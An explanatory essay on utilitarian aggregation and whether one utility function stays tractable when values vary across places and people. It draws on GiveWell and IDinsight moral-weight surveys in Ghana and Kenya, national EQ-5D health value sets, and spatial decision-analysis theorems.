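# Why one utility function becomes intractable when values differ across places and people

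## Utility functions, utilitarian sums and what it means for values to differ

Utilitarianism is a family of ethical theories in which the best action or policy is the one that produces the most total well-being. In its classic statement, *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham calls the community a "fictitious body" and says its interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it".

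Economists and decision theorists later turned that sentence into a procedure. It assigns each person a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that are better by that person's standards. It then puts everyone's numbers on one scale, adds them up for each outcome, and picks the outcome with the highest total. These totals form another utility function, for the whole society.

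Using one utility function for everyone is easy enough when they all want the same thing and a planner knows how much good each unit of it does. It gets harder when people in different places value different things, and some critics think a single function then becomes intractable. Judging that claim requires first defining "utility", "values differ" and "intractable", because each has several meanings.

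### From rankings to numbers

Suppose a person ranks a finite list of options from worst to best, with ties allowed. Her ranking is complete if, for any two options, she places one at least as high as the other. It is transitive if, whenever she places B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, she also places C at least as high as A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a utility function can represent her ranking exactly when the ranking meets both conditions. If it does, we can line the options up in order and number them, which gives the utility function.

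Numbers of this kind are ordinal, meaning they represent only order, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 900. That makes them useless for averaging. The encyclopedia gives an example with two pairs of prospects, one with utilities 2 and 4 and the other with 0 and 5. At even odds, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four in the same order, but the second pair now averages 5 and comes out ahead, although nothing about the person has changed. Adding ordinal numbers across people has the same problem.

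A utilitarian sum needs cardinal utility, in which the sizes of the gaps between numbers are meaningful. The usual way to measure it is to ask people about gambles, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944. Suppose someone likes Amsterdam least as a holiday, Cardiff most, and Bangkok somewhere in between. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and we vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok's utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If it happened at a chance of 1/20 instead, Bangkok would be only slightly better than Amsterdam for her, compared with how much better Cardiff is.

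The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam were assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have to get 4, and the new function would equal four times the old one plus one. In general, if *u* represents someone's preferences over lotteries, then *au* + *b* also represents them for any positive *a* and any *b*. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The ratio between gaps stays the same, so on either scale the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

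Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved when this works. The person's preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive, and they must satisfy two more conditions:

- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good for her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does after someone mixes each of them with the same chance of the same third thing.

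A person can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if their preferences meet all four conditions. Expected utility is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. The preferences determine the utility function except for its zero and its unit.

None of the four axioms is beyond dispute. The best-known objection is to Independence and comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Suppose one of a hundred tickets will be drawn. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. If the $2,400 that both options pay on those 66 tickets is removed, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many people now prefer the $2,500. Independence rules out that pair of choices, since the only change was to something the two options had in common. No von Neumann-Morgenstern utility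 function can represent the preferences of people who choose this way.

Completeness matters more for differences in value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts incommensurable goods among four major challenges to expected utility theory. It expresses doubt that a person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, which is the sort of comparison a planner faces.

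Even where the method succeeds, it measures a person's attitude to gambles. Treating the numbers as amounts of good that an ethicist may add up is a further step. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal character of their function had any normative significance. Each person's function also has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so we cannot yet justify an interpersonal comparison, a claim that one person's gain is larger than another's.

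### Adding the numbers up

A social welfare function is a rule that takes everyone's utilities and returns one ranking of outcomes. The utilitarian rule ranks *x* at least as high as *y* when *u*₁(*x*) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*) is at least as large as *u*₁(*y*) + … + *u*ₙ(*y*). Some versions multiply each person's utility by a weight before adding.

Nearly every proposal satisfies the Pareto principle: if nobody prefers *x* to *y* and at least one person prefers *y*, then *y* is better. An option is Pareto-optimal when no available option is better in this sense. Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* describes such an improvement as a move by unanimous consent. The plain sum satisfies the principle because raising one person's utility and lowering nobody's raises the total. But the principle settles very little. When people divide a single good that all of them want more of, every division that wastes nothing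 is Pareto-optimal, including the one that gives everything to one person.

A utilitarian sum can rank an option that pleases fewer people higher if one of them has more at stake. In one of Moulin's examples, five people share an office and must settle on one of six programmes of background music. Some programmes please two of them and others please three. If everybody cares about music equally, the sum is highest for a programme that pleases three. But if one listener gets 10 from music he likes and nothing from music he dislikes, while the others have less at stake, the sum is higher for a programme that pleases him and one colleague than for any that pleases three people. An egalitarian rule, which gives priority to the worst-off, still selects a programme that pleases three.

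Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, describe utilitarianism as insensitive to inequality of utility and as giving priority to whoever benefits most. This does not mean favouring the rich. If each extra unit of consumption benefits a person less the more she already has, maximising the sum directs resources to people who have little.

A small example will be useful throughout. Two towns, Upper and Lower, lie on the same river and have to agree on a dam, a low weir, or no dam at all. Treat each town as if it were one person, with these utilities:

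| Option | Upper | Lower | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Weir | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| No dam | 0 | 10 | 10 |

On the lottery reading, the 4s mean that each town would be as content with the weir as with a 40% chance of its favourite option and a 60% chance of its least favourite. All three options are Pareto-optimal, since switching from any one to another makes a town worse off. The plain sum is 10 for the dam, 10 for no dam and 8 for the weir, so maximising it rules out the compromise without settling which town should get its way. Adding the scores also requires assuming that Upper's 10 and Lower's 10 are the same size, which the lotteries did not establish.

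### What the numbers measure

The table does not specify what the towns have 10 of. Most philosophers sort the possible answers as Derek Parfit did in 1984, a scheme that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls the "now-standard taxonomy" and criticises. On hedonistic theories, utility measures how happy a life is, usually understood as its balance of pleasure over pain. On desire theories, it measures how far a person gets what she wants. On objective-list theories, it measures how much she has of certain things that are good for her, such as knowledge or friendship, which need not consist of pleasure or getting what she wants.

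According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists moved from pleasure to desire because pleasures are inside people's heads and hard to measure, especially when one person's must be compared with another's. Choices, by contrast, can be observed, and economists could build utility functions from them.

The drawback is that people's wants adapt to their circumstances. Blackorby and colleagues take up the economist Amartya Sen's complaint that the underdog learns to want only what he can get. If Lower has done without something for generations, it may not ask for much of it, and a function fitted to its choices will show a small loss where the real one may be large. Blackorby and colleagues propose relying on the self-interested preferences of people who are fully informed and, possibly, autonomous. That seems ethically right, but a planner can no longer simply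 infer those preferences from what people choose.

Lists avoid the problem of adapted wants, but somebody has to decide how much each item counts. Moulin objects that an index of basic goods imposes the same trade-offs on every citizen, even though a person's own trade-off between, say, health and wealth is an important part of her values.

### How values differ

The phrase "people in different places value different things" covers at least three situations, and they are not equally troublesome for a utilitarian.

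The same good can do more for one person or place than for another. Blackorby and colleagues give the example of a musician, who may have far more use than most people for fingers that move quickly. A thousand litres of water does more for a town in drought than for one with full reservoirs. Bentham already gave a chapter to such differences, "Circumstances influencing Sensibility". These differences are an objection to adding up the goods themselves, as if a litre were worth the same everywhere. If anything, they are a reason to add utilities instead, since that sum favours sending goods where they do most.

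People also trade goods off against each other at different rates. In Moulin's example, a worker takes a dangerous job because it pays well, but his neighbour would not. Upper and Lower might both want cheap electricity and fish in the river, yet disagree about how many fish a megawatt is worth. Separate utility functions for the two towns can represent this disagreement, but a single set of weights on electricity and fish would misrepresent the trade-off for at least one of them.

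Disagreement about what counts at all is a harder case. Imagine that many people in Lower believe the river matters in its own right, and that damming it would be wrong even if nobody minded. Utilitarians are usually welfarists, who think well-being is the only thing with value in itself. A welfarist planner can enter Lower's belief in the sum as one more preference, but the belief is about the value of the river, not the value of satisfying people's preferences. If she counts the preference, the river matters only as much as people care about it, and if she leaves it out, the river doesn't matter at all, so she takes a side either way. The encyclopedia's entry on well-being gives a more familiar example. People who think wrongdoers deserve punishment even when it benefits no one are rejecting welfarism, and no adjustment to anyone's utility function will give them what they are asking for.

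In the river table, Lower's 0 for the dam could reflect a greater need for water, a greater fondness for fish or a conviction about rivers. A planner who has only the numbers cannot tell which.

### What "intractable" can mean

There are also at least four complaints that someone might have in mind in calling a single utility function intractable.

One possibility is that no fact determines the utility function. Two planners could have all the evidence and still write down different functions, and nothing would show that either was mistaken. The exchange rate between Upper's units and Lower's may be like this. If so, more research will not settle it, and someone has to choose the rate.

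A single utility function can also be intractable because no function meets all the conditions people want it to meet. Suppose three people rank three options: the first prefers *x* to *y* to *z*, the second *y* to *z* to *x*, and the third *z* to *x* to *y*. Suppose also that we want a function that agrees with the majority on every pair. Two of the three people prefer *x* to *y*, two prefer *y* to *z*, and two prefer *z* to *x*. These majority preferences form a cycle, so not even an ordinal function can represent them. This problem is logical, and the only solution is to drop or weaken one of the conditions.

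Or the function may exist and satisfy every condition, but need too many judgments for anyone to understand or check. Twenty goods in fifty places require a thousand weights, and more if the value of one good depends on how much there is of another. A ministry could fill in a thousand numbers, but it is much less clear that anyone could tell whether a particular one was right.

Finally, learning or computing the function may take too much data or computation. If towns along a river are deciding which of thirty possible works to build, there are more than a billion combinations. The planner cannot just judge the works one at a time if they affect one another. This problem is close to what computer scientists mean by "intractable", and it is the one that cheaper data, faster machines or a good approximation can help with most.

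It is easy to confuse one of these with another, for instance by concluding that a function doesn't exist because it would be hard to estimate. Different combinations of the four arise at different steps of the utilitarian procedure: writing the functions down, putting them on one scale, adding them and searching for the best option. The sections that follow first cover how much values differ, then these steps in roughly that order.

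## How much values differ between places and between people

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donors' money to health and poverty programmes, has to compare outcomes that have no common price. It can pay, for instance, for nets that prevent malaria deaths or for cash grants to very poor households. To choose, it gives each outcome a moral weight, a number on a scale where doubling one person's consumption for a year is 1. Until 2019 its staff supplied these weights. In August of that year, they put preventing the death of a child under five at about 48 and preventing the death of anyone older at 85.

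GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to find out what people in the places it funds would have said.

### Lives against income in Ghana and Kenya

Between May and September 2019, IDinsight surveyed about 1,820 adults from poor households in two counties of Kenya and two districts of Ghana. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that consumption in the sample averaged $329 per person a year and that 44% of respondents could read and write.

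In one set of questions, interviewers described an imaginary disease that kills 20 in 1,000 people over ten years. They asked how much of their own money respondents would pay, in instalments if necessary, for a medicine or vaccine that cuts the risk by 5 in 1,000. Dividing the answer by the change in risk gives what economists call the value of a statistical life. Respondents who passed a comprehension check offered $393 on average, adjusted for local prices, which gives $393 / 0.005, or about $78,600.

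In another set of questions, respondents decided how to spend a community budget. In the version printed in IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019), Program A saves six children under five and gives $1,000 to each of five very poor families. Program B saves five children and gives $1,000 to each of X families. Interviewers varied X. Someone who picks A when X is 45 and B when X is 55 values saving the sixth child at between 40 and 50 cash transfers. If a respondent never switched, interviewers tried 1,000 transfers and then 10,000.

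IDinsight converted both results into GiveWell's units by dividing by $286, an estimate of what it costs to double a very poor person's consumption for a year. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) sets them beside the staff's numbers:

| Source of the weights | Death averted, under 5 | Death averted, 5 and over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Respondents' willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
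| Respondents' choices between programmes | 318 | 167 |

The respondents valued averting deaths more highly relative to income than GiveWell's staff did. They also prioritized young children over older people, while the staff had done the opposite.

The gap between the two countries is harder to interpret. Willingness to pay implied a value of about $88,000 in Kenya and $72,000 in Ghana, a difference of 23%. But the implied value was $90,000 among respondents who heard about the 5-in-1,000 reduction first and $67,000 among those who heard about a 10-in-1,000 reduction first. These two figures should be equal if people pay in proportion to the risk reduction, yet they differ by more than the country figures do. Only about a third of respondents said at the first attempt that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than one of 2 in 1,000, though Redfern and colleagues point out that highly literate populations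 also have trouble with such comparisons.

Most of this variation is in how people trade goods off against each other. Some is probably in how much a dollar benefits them, since willingness to pay rose with household consumption.

The answers about age depended heavily on the method. When respondents said what they would pay, they valued a child under five at 1.1 times an adult under 40. When the same people chose between programmes that saved different age groups, the ratio was about 9, and the estimated value for people over 40 was negative. Redfern and colleagues advise against taking the negative number literally. It arose because many respondents chose the younger group every time. Nobody in the interviews argued that older people's lives were bad for the community.

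People gave different kinds of reasons for favouring children. Some mentioned how much a child could still achieve, which a utilitarian can count as a larger benefit from the same rescue. Others appealed to "fair innings", the idea that everyone is owed a reasonable span of life before anyone gets more. Fair innings is a view about what counts, which an unweighted sum of well-being cannot represent.

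### Answers that set no exchange rate

About 38% of respondents always chose the programme that saved the extra child, even when the other one offered the maximum of 10,000 cash transfers ($10 million). Another 8% always chose the cash. The remaining 54% switched at some point, about half of them at an implied value of $30,000 or less per life.

A researcher can put both an upper and a lower bound on a person's exchange rate when she switches. If she never switches, the researcher has only the lower bound, so her rate could be $11 million or $11 billion, or she may not have one.

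Respondents who never switch make the average nearly meaningless. Suppose that 62 of 100 respondents value a life at $30,000 and the other 38 never switch. If those 38 would have switched at $10 million, the mean is about $3.8 million. If they would have switched at $1 billion, it is about $380 million. A planner might prefer the median, which is $30,000 in both cases, but it has an upper bound only if more than half of respondents switch. In Kenya 23.8% of respondents never switched, but in Ghana 52.1% never did, so the median of the Ghanaian sample has no upper bound.

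Redfern and colleagues fitted a statistical model to people's first three choices and estimated a value of 91 transfers of $1,000 per child (standard error 44). The estimate was 14.5 for Kenya alone (standard error 67) and 201 for Ghana (standard error 1,352). These errors are so large that the fourteenfold gap is no evidence of a difference between the two countries. The model also assumes that all respondents share the same preferences, which is implausible given that they split 38 to 8 to 54.

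The shares of people who never switched are better evidence that the samples differed, but it isn't clear that they differed in values. Some respondents said that no amount of money could justify giving up the chance to save a life. Others doubted that the cash would be handed out or spent properly, which is a belief about cash programmes rather than a value. GiveWell adds that some may have worried about looking callous.

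Suppose a respondent sincerely ranks saving a life above any amount of cash, and would also take any chance of saving one, however small, over cash for certain. Her preferences then violate Continuity, one of the four conditions for an expected-utility function, because no gamble on saving a life is exactly as good to her as the cash. The interviewers did not ask about such gambles, so we don't know how many respondents would choose this way. Another respondent might refuse to compare lives with money at all, which would make her preferences incomplete. Both respondents disagree with GiveWell about what counts and how it counts, and a better estimate of the exchange rate between lives and money would not settle that disagreement.

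In November 2019, GiveWell moved partway towards the respondents' values by setting both of its weights for averting a death to 100, citing the survey and other arguments for putting more weight on health. It went no further because it did not trust the answers as a coherent picture of people's preferences, and because it thought that values above $10 million, even if sincere, did not help it allocate resources (GiveWell, 2020). I think the second point is hard to avoid for anyone with a fixed budget, since taking those answers at face value would mean never funding cash while any life could still be saved, although it does overrule more than a third of the people surveyed.

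For the relative value of different ages, GiveWell then gave 60% of the weight to a poll of about 70 of its largest donors, 10% to a staff member's earlier numbers, and 30% to a standard measure of years of life lost. It used that measure partly as a proxy for the survey, because the survey's own results by age were too jagged. GiveWell (2025) gives 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a forty-year-old, and calls the current approach unsatisfactory.

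In 2025 IDinsight ran pilots in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, India, to test whether better questions would eliminate the refusals. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* (2025) gives the planned size as about 100 people each. Interviewers asked people to explain the scenario back to them, gave them time to think, and warned them that hypothetical choices usually differ from real ones. They also tried rewards designed to encourage honest answers.

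IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* found that none of this made the answers more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still refused every cash offer, close to the Kenyan share in 2019. Many also refused to trade cash against reducing anaemia in children, and nearly all refused when the alternative was access to family planning for a young woman. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that many of the people who put saving lives first gave deontological reasons, appealing to duties rather than results. The pilots were small, but they make it less likely that the 2019 refusals were mainly due to confusion. People may still have been saying what they thought they ought to say.

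### One state of health, many scores

Health economists have estimated whole utility functions, country by country. They use the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire on which patients report problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each answer runs from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems), so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. A country's value set assigns each state a number, with 1 for full health, 0 for death and negative numbers for states worse than death. Researchers usually derive it from interviews with about a thousand members of the public, who say, for example, how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in worse health.

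*Predicting EQ-5D-5L crosswalk from the PROMIS-29 profile* uses national values converted from an older version of the EQ-5D. The worst state, 55555, scores −0.594 in the United Kingdom, −0.530 in France and −0.205 in Germany. A year in that state therefore cancels out more than half a year of full health on the British values, but about a fifth of a year on the German ones.

Countries also disagree about which health problems are worst. *In varietate concordia* (Pinheiro, Feldens and colleagues, 2024) compared the value sets of 13 European Union countries. Extreme pain lowered the score most in nine of them, extreme anxiety or depression in Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands, and extreme trouble with mobility in Hungary. Sweden ranked mobility last. The researchers sorted the countries into five clusters, which did not reliably follow geography. Denmark was in a cluster with Ireland, and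 Hungary with Italy and Portugal. The clusters became less distinct when the researchers allowed for the uncertainty in each country's estimates.

People in neighbouring countries can value the same health states quite differently. *EQ-5D-5L: a value set for Romania* found that Romanians rated 91% of 86 health states higher than Hungarians did, by as much as 0.59 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. The two groups disagreed about trade-offs, such as how much mobility is worth giving up to be free of pain.

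*International comparison of experience-based health state values at the population level* tests whether people who actually have the same health problems rate their health the same in different countries. It uses surveys from 15 countries between 1993 and 2002, in which people rated their own health from 0 to 100. A gap between two countries in such ratings is hard to interpret. The same pain may be harder to live with where care is worse, in which case the gap reflects a difference in what the condition does to people. Or people in the two countries may just use the scale differently.

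Some of the variation between value sets comes from the methods. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* reports that 34.6% of states were worse than death under the original British value set for the older, three-level questionnaire, but only 5.1% were under England's set for the five-level one. People's views of illness are unlikely to have changed that much. By contrast, *EQ-5D population norms for England* applies the five-level sets for England and the United Kingdom to the same 7,169 people and finds that average scores differ by only 0.006. However, most of those people were fairly healthy, and value sets differ least for mild problems.

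In *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses*, Schouten, Frederix and colleagues (2026) rescored the patients in two international trials with different countries' value sets. One trial tested supervised exercise in 357 people with metastatic breast cancer, and the other compared two forms of dialysis in 1,360 people with kidney failure. The same questionnaire answers gave the breast cancer patients an average score for a year alive of 0.762 with the Dutch value set and 0.889 with the Polish one. Spanish patients ranked first of six national groups and Polish patients fifth when everyone was scored with the German value set, but the two swapped places when each group was scored with its own country's set.

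In the dialysis trial, the averages ranged from 0.673 to 0.807. The lowest came from the older British values. Replacing them with the British set published in March 2026 raises that average to 0.753 and narrows the range across countries from 0.133 to about 0.10, so an out-of-date method accounted for roughly a quarter of the original range.

The comparison between treatments changed less. The new treatment did better in both trials under every value set. The estimated probability that it was worth its cost changed by at most 8 percentage points in the breast cancer trial and 11 in the dialysis trial. A value set that gives low scores lowers them in both arms of a trial, so much of the difference cancels out. Schouten and colleagues expect larger effects for treatments that prevent very poor health or death.

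### Surveys across many countries

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) covered far more places with a much cruder question. Players of an online game decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it was about to crash. The study collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied between countries. In a cluster of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, the preference for the young was much weaker than elsewhere.

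Some of the game's choices concern whether a pedestrian's social status or obedience to the traffic signal should have any bearing on who lives. But the players were volunteers, mostly young, male and college-educated, so the country averages describe people who play such games. The game also had no option to treat the two groups equally. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) offered that option, and most people chose it when the groups differed in features such as sex or social status. A forced choice can therefore make people who think a feature should not count appear to have a small preference.

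The Global Preferences Survey, reported in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk et al., 2018), covered about 80,000 people in 76 countries, using samples meant to represent each population. It measured patience, willingness to take risks, trust, altruism, and readiness to return favours and to punish unfairness. Patience and risk-taking are mostly about trade-offs between now and later or between safe and uncertain gains, while altruism and punishing unfairness come closer to disagreement about what matters. Average answers varied between countries, but country accounted for only around a tenth of the variation between individuals in each trait.

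That fraction probably understates the role of country somewhat, because random error in individual answers counts as variation within a country but largely cancels in an average over a thousand people. The questions also may not measure the same thing everywhere. Bauer, Chytilová and Miguel (2020), in *Using survey questions to measure preferences*, compared survey answers with real-money choices among low-income people in Nairobi. Answers to hypothetical versions of the choices predicted what people did, but people's descriptions of themselves as patient or willing to take risks did not.

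### Place as a stand-in for a person

We can do a similar calculation for a moral question using the survey in Ghana and Kenya, where 52% of Ghanaians and 24% of Kenyans refused every cash offer. Despite this large gap, country accounts for only about 8.5% of the variance in who refused. If we knew nothing about each person, our best guess would be that they did not refuse, and we would be right 62% of the time. If we knew their country, we would guess that every Ghanaian refused and every Kenyan did not, and we would be right 64% of the time.

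It is also unclear whether country itself explains the gap. Only 19% of people in the Ghanaian sample could read and write, compared with 68% in the Kenyan sample, and 47% were Muslim, compared with 12%. IDinsight also chose the regions for their poverty and child mortality, so Redfern and colleagues warn that the results represent neither country. A view of life and money that seems Ghanaian might instead be common among people with little schooling, or in one district.

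Knowing where people live is more useful when a planner needs an average. A health ministry that has to give a treatment one score for everyone would do better to use its own population's value set than a foreign one, given how far apart the Dutch and Polish scores were. But many of the people covered will differ from the average, and some may reject the trade-off it is based on.

The river example treated each town as if it were one person. Lower's 0 for the dam could be an average over some residents who would accept it for cheaper electricity and others who would refuse it at any price. Giving each town its own utility function accounts for differences between the towns but leaves the disagreement between neighbours, which may be most of it.

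## Writing one value function for many places

Even if neighbours agreed about everything, someone would still have to compare outcomes that vary from place to place. Suppose a single planner decides for a whole region by her own judgment. Each option leads to a different map of, say, July temperatures, and she has to score every map, with higher scores for better maps.

Simon, Kirkwood and Keller (2014), in *Decision Analysis with Geographically Varying Outcomes*, worked out when a simple formula can do this. Their running example is a large park that would cool some parts of a desert city more than others. Write *z*ᵢ for the temperature in district *i*. In a region with three or more districts, the formula

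*V* = *a*₁*v*(*z*₁) + *a*₂*v*(*z*₂) + … + *a*ₘ*v*(*z*ₘ)

can represent the planner's ranking if and only if her preferences meet six conditions. The function *v* converts temperature into value and is the same in every district. The weight *a*ᵢ is a positive number for how much district *i* matters to her.

Four of the six conditions are mild. Her ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and every district must affect it. Simon and colleagues expect practical decisions to always meet these four, although the people in Ghana and Kenya who refused every cash offer may well have violated one. The other two conditions are more restrictive.

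### Independence and homogeneity

Pairwise spatial preferential independence concerns maps that differ in only two districts. Suppose one plan leaves those districts at 35°C and 45°C, another leaves them at 38°C and 42°C, and temperatures elsewhere are the same under both plans. If the planner prefers the second plan, she must still prefer it when the temperatures elsewhere change equally under both plans. The theorem requires at least three districts because with only two there are no other temperatures to change, so the condition would rule nothing out.

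This condition restricts only what the planner values, so events in one place can still affect another. For example, a dam upstream can dry out fields downstream without violating the condition, because the map already shows the dry fields.

Homogeneity holds if, for any given temperature interval, every district has the same midvalue. The midvalue is the temperature that splits the interval into two changes she values equally. Suppose she would let every other district warm from 43°C to 45°C in return for cooling one district from 48°C to 40°C, and would accept exactly the same warming in return for cooling that district from 40°C to 36°C. She then values both coolings equally, so 40°C is that district's midvalue between 36°C and 48°C.

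The formula follows from the two conditions. Independence alone gives each district its own function *v*ᵢ, whose values the planner can add. If she sets *v*ᵢ(48) = 0 and *v*ᵢ(36) = 1, a midvalue of 40°C means that *v*ᵢ(40) = 1/2. She can then find the midvalues of the intervals on either side, which are worth 1/4 and 3/4, and keep splitting as finely as she likes. If all the midvalues match across districts, the functions are identical and she needs only a single *v*.

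Once she has *v*, she can find the weights. She imagines maps with one district at the best temperature and all the others at the worst, and picks the map she likes most. Suppose it is the one that cools the centre. She then asks what temperature in the centre would be just as good as cooling only the eastern suburbs to 36°C. If the answer is 40°C, the eastern suburbs have half the weight of the centre, since *v*(40) = 1/2.

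Many planners average the temperatures on a map. This is a special case of the formula that requires every midvalue to lie halfway between its endpoints, which would put this one at 42°C. With a midvalue of 40°C and three equally weighted districts, the planner is indifferent between 40°C everywhere and a map with 36°C, 40°C and 48°C, even though the uneven map is 1.3°C hotter on average.

Adding up value district by district also makes the best plan much easier to find. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with ten tracts of land in Phoenix, Arizona, where greener development cools the nights but uses more water. Each tract can follow one of three strategies, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible plans. Because the total is a sum over tracts, the planner can choose the best strategy for each tract separately, which takes only 30 evaluations. With made-up weights of 0.6 on night cooling and 0.4 on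 saving water, the best plan uses compact development in seven tracts, watered "oasis" development in two and desert landscaping in one.

Those weights of 0.6 and 0.4 apply in every tract. With several goods, the simple formula trades them off at the same rate everywhere. A planner who thinks a megawatt is worth more fish in Upper than in Lower cannot use this formula.

### What happens when the conditions fail

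According to Simon and colleagues, homogeneity usually fails when a planner thinks the same level means something qualitatively different in different places. Suppose farmers in one district grow a crop that dies above 44°C. Cooling that district from 48°C to 44°C saves the harvest, and the planner values that change as much as cooling from 44°C to 36°C. The midvalue is therefore 44°C in that district, while it is 40°C everywhere else. The planner has to give the district its own value function, because raising the district's weight would multiply all of its values by the same number and leave the midvalue unchanged.

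If every district needs its own value function, the number of judgments rises quickly. Suppose a region has 200 districts and the planner assesses five points to fix each function. If all districts share one function, an assumption called homogeneity, she needs five points and 200 weights, or 205 judgments. If each district has its own, she needs 1,000 points and 200 weights, or 1,200 judgments. In a working paper, Simon, Kirkwood and Keller (2011) called homogeneity "likely to be necessary for tractability" in most realistic cases. They were discussing values that vary smoothly across a map, where the planner could need infinitely many functions, one for each location.

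For 200 districts, though, 1,200 judgments may still be manageable, since they would take 20 hours at one a minute. The planner can also reduce the number by assuming more about the shape of her functions. If the position of a midvalue within an interval depends only on the interval's length, each function is exponential and one midvalue determines it. She then needs 400 judgments, although that shape can't describe a crop that dies at a particular temperature. If she instead sorts the districts into four types, each with its own function, she needs 20 points and 200 weights, barely more than with full homogeneity.

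Differences in values between places make a single value function hard to write mainly when they follow no pattern the planner can recognise. This may be common, since European countries' health values fell into clusters that did not reliably match geography.

Liesiö, Harju and Virtanen (2019), in *Spatial multi-attribute decision analysis with attribute specific spatial weights*, allow an area to matter a lot for one good and little for another. For ten goods and 200 districts, this takes 2,000 weights instead of 210. Instead of asking for them all, they accept rough comparisons, such as that one area is at least as important as another. They tried this on the problem of placing two main and three secondary air bases. The comparisons cut 30 possible arrangements to five, all with the main bases at the same two sites, but someone still had to choose among the five.

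A failure of independence is harder to deal with. In a row of four districts, a planner can restore forest in either the second or the third. If only the first already has forest, restoring the second is better because it joins two patches into a larger habitat. If only the fourth has forest, restoring the third is better for the same reason. Her preference depends on the first and fourth districts even though neither plan changes them, so no sum of district values can represent it.

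The planner could add a term for each pair of districts, but 200 districts form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. Writing one term a minute would take her more than eight working weeks. The districts also form over 1.3 million triples. Usually most of these terms would be zero. If only districts that share a border interact, an ordinary map of 200 districts has fewer than 600 relevant pairs. But wildlife, traffic and epidemics can also link districts that don't share a border, so she has to know which pairs matter before she can leave any out. Once the function includes interactions, she also can no longer choose the best option for each district separately.

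All of this assumes that the planner knows which map each option will produce. If she is unsure, she needs a cardinal function, which *Preference Functions for Spatial Risk Analysis* (Keller and Simon, 2019) lists among the main challenges in measuring risk across a region. Adding up values district by district then also requires a stronger condition, that only each district's own probabilities matter. Suppose one plan gives even odds that two districts will both be at 36°C or both be at 48°C. Under another plan, one district will be at 36°C and the other at 48°C, with a coin toss deciding which. Each district faces the same odds under both plans, so the stronger condition requires the planner to be indifferent between them. But she may prefer the second plan if she especially wants to avoid a day when both districts are at 48°C.

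### The planner's values and the residents' values

So far, the planner has made all the judgments. In another example from Simon and colleagues, a planner places three fire stations in a city beside a bay, with a river running through it. She gives the most weight to fast responses near the mouth of the river and does not care about response times at the city's very edges. By her values, the best sites are closer to the river and the bay than the sites that minimise average response time. People who live at the edges would presumably have chosen other weights.

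This city has infinitely many locations, so the planner cannot weigh them one by one. Simon and colleagues fit a smooth surface to a few of her judgments, using a formula that they say has no theoretical justification beyond matching the pattern she wants. This makes the task manageable, but the formula then sets the weights for most of the city.

Homogeneity is likewise a condition on the planner's preferences. It can hold even if residents of different districts disagree, because she can choose to treat a degree of cooling the same way everywhere. If she follows the residents' preferences instead, each *v*ᵢ has to represent what people in district *i* want. Homogeneity then becomes a claim about the residents' preferences, and the differences between national health values make that claim hard to believe. The weights also change meaning, because they must now convert one group's utility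 into another's.

### Making place part of the function

A defender of the single function can reply that one can always be written. Let *w*(*z*, *i*) be the value of temperature *z* in district *i*. This one function of two variables replaces the 200 separate functions, and the total value is the sum of *w*(*z*ᵢ, *i*) over the districts.

This is correct as long as the planner has a consistent ranking that she can add up by district, and the result does rank maps. However, it contains the same 1,200 judgments as before, and it predicts less than a common *v* would. If the city takes in a new district, a planner with a common *v* needs one more judgment, the district's weight, while a planner with *w* needs six and can't infer them from the other 200 districts.

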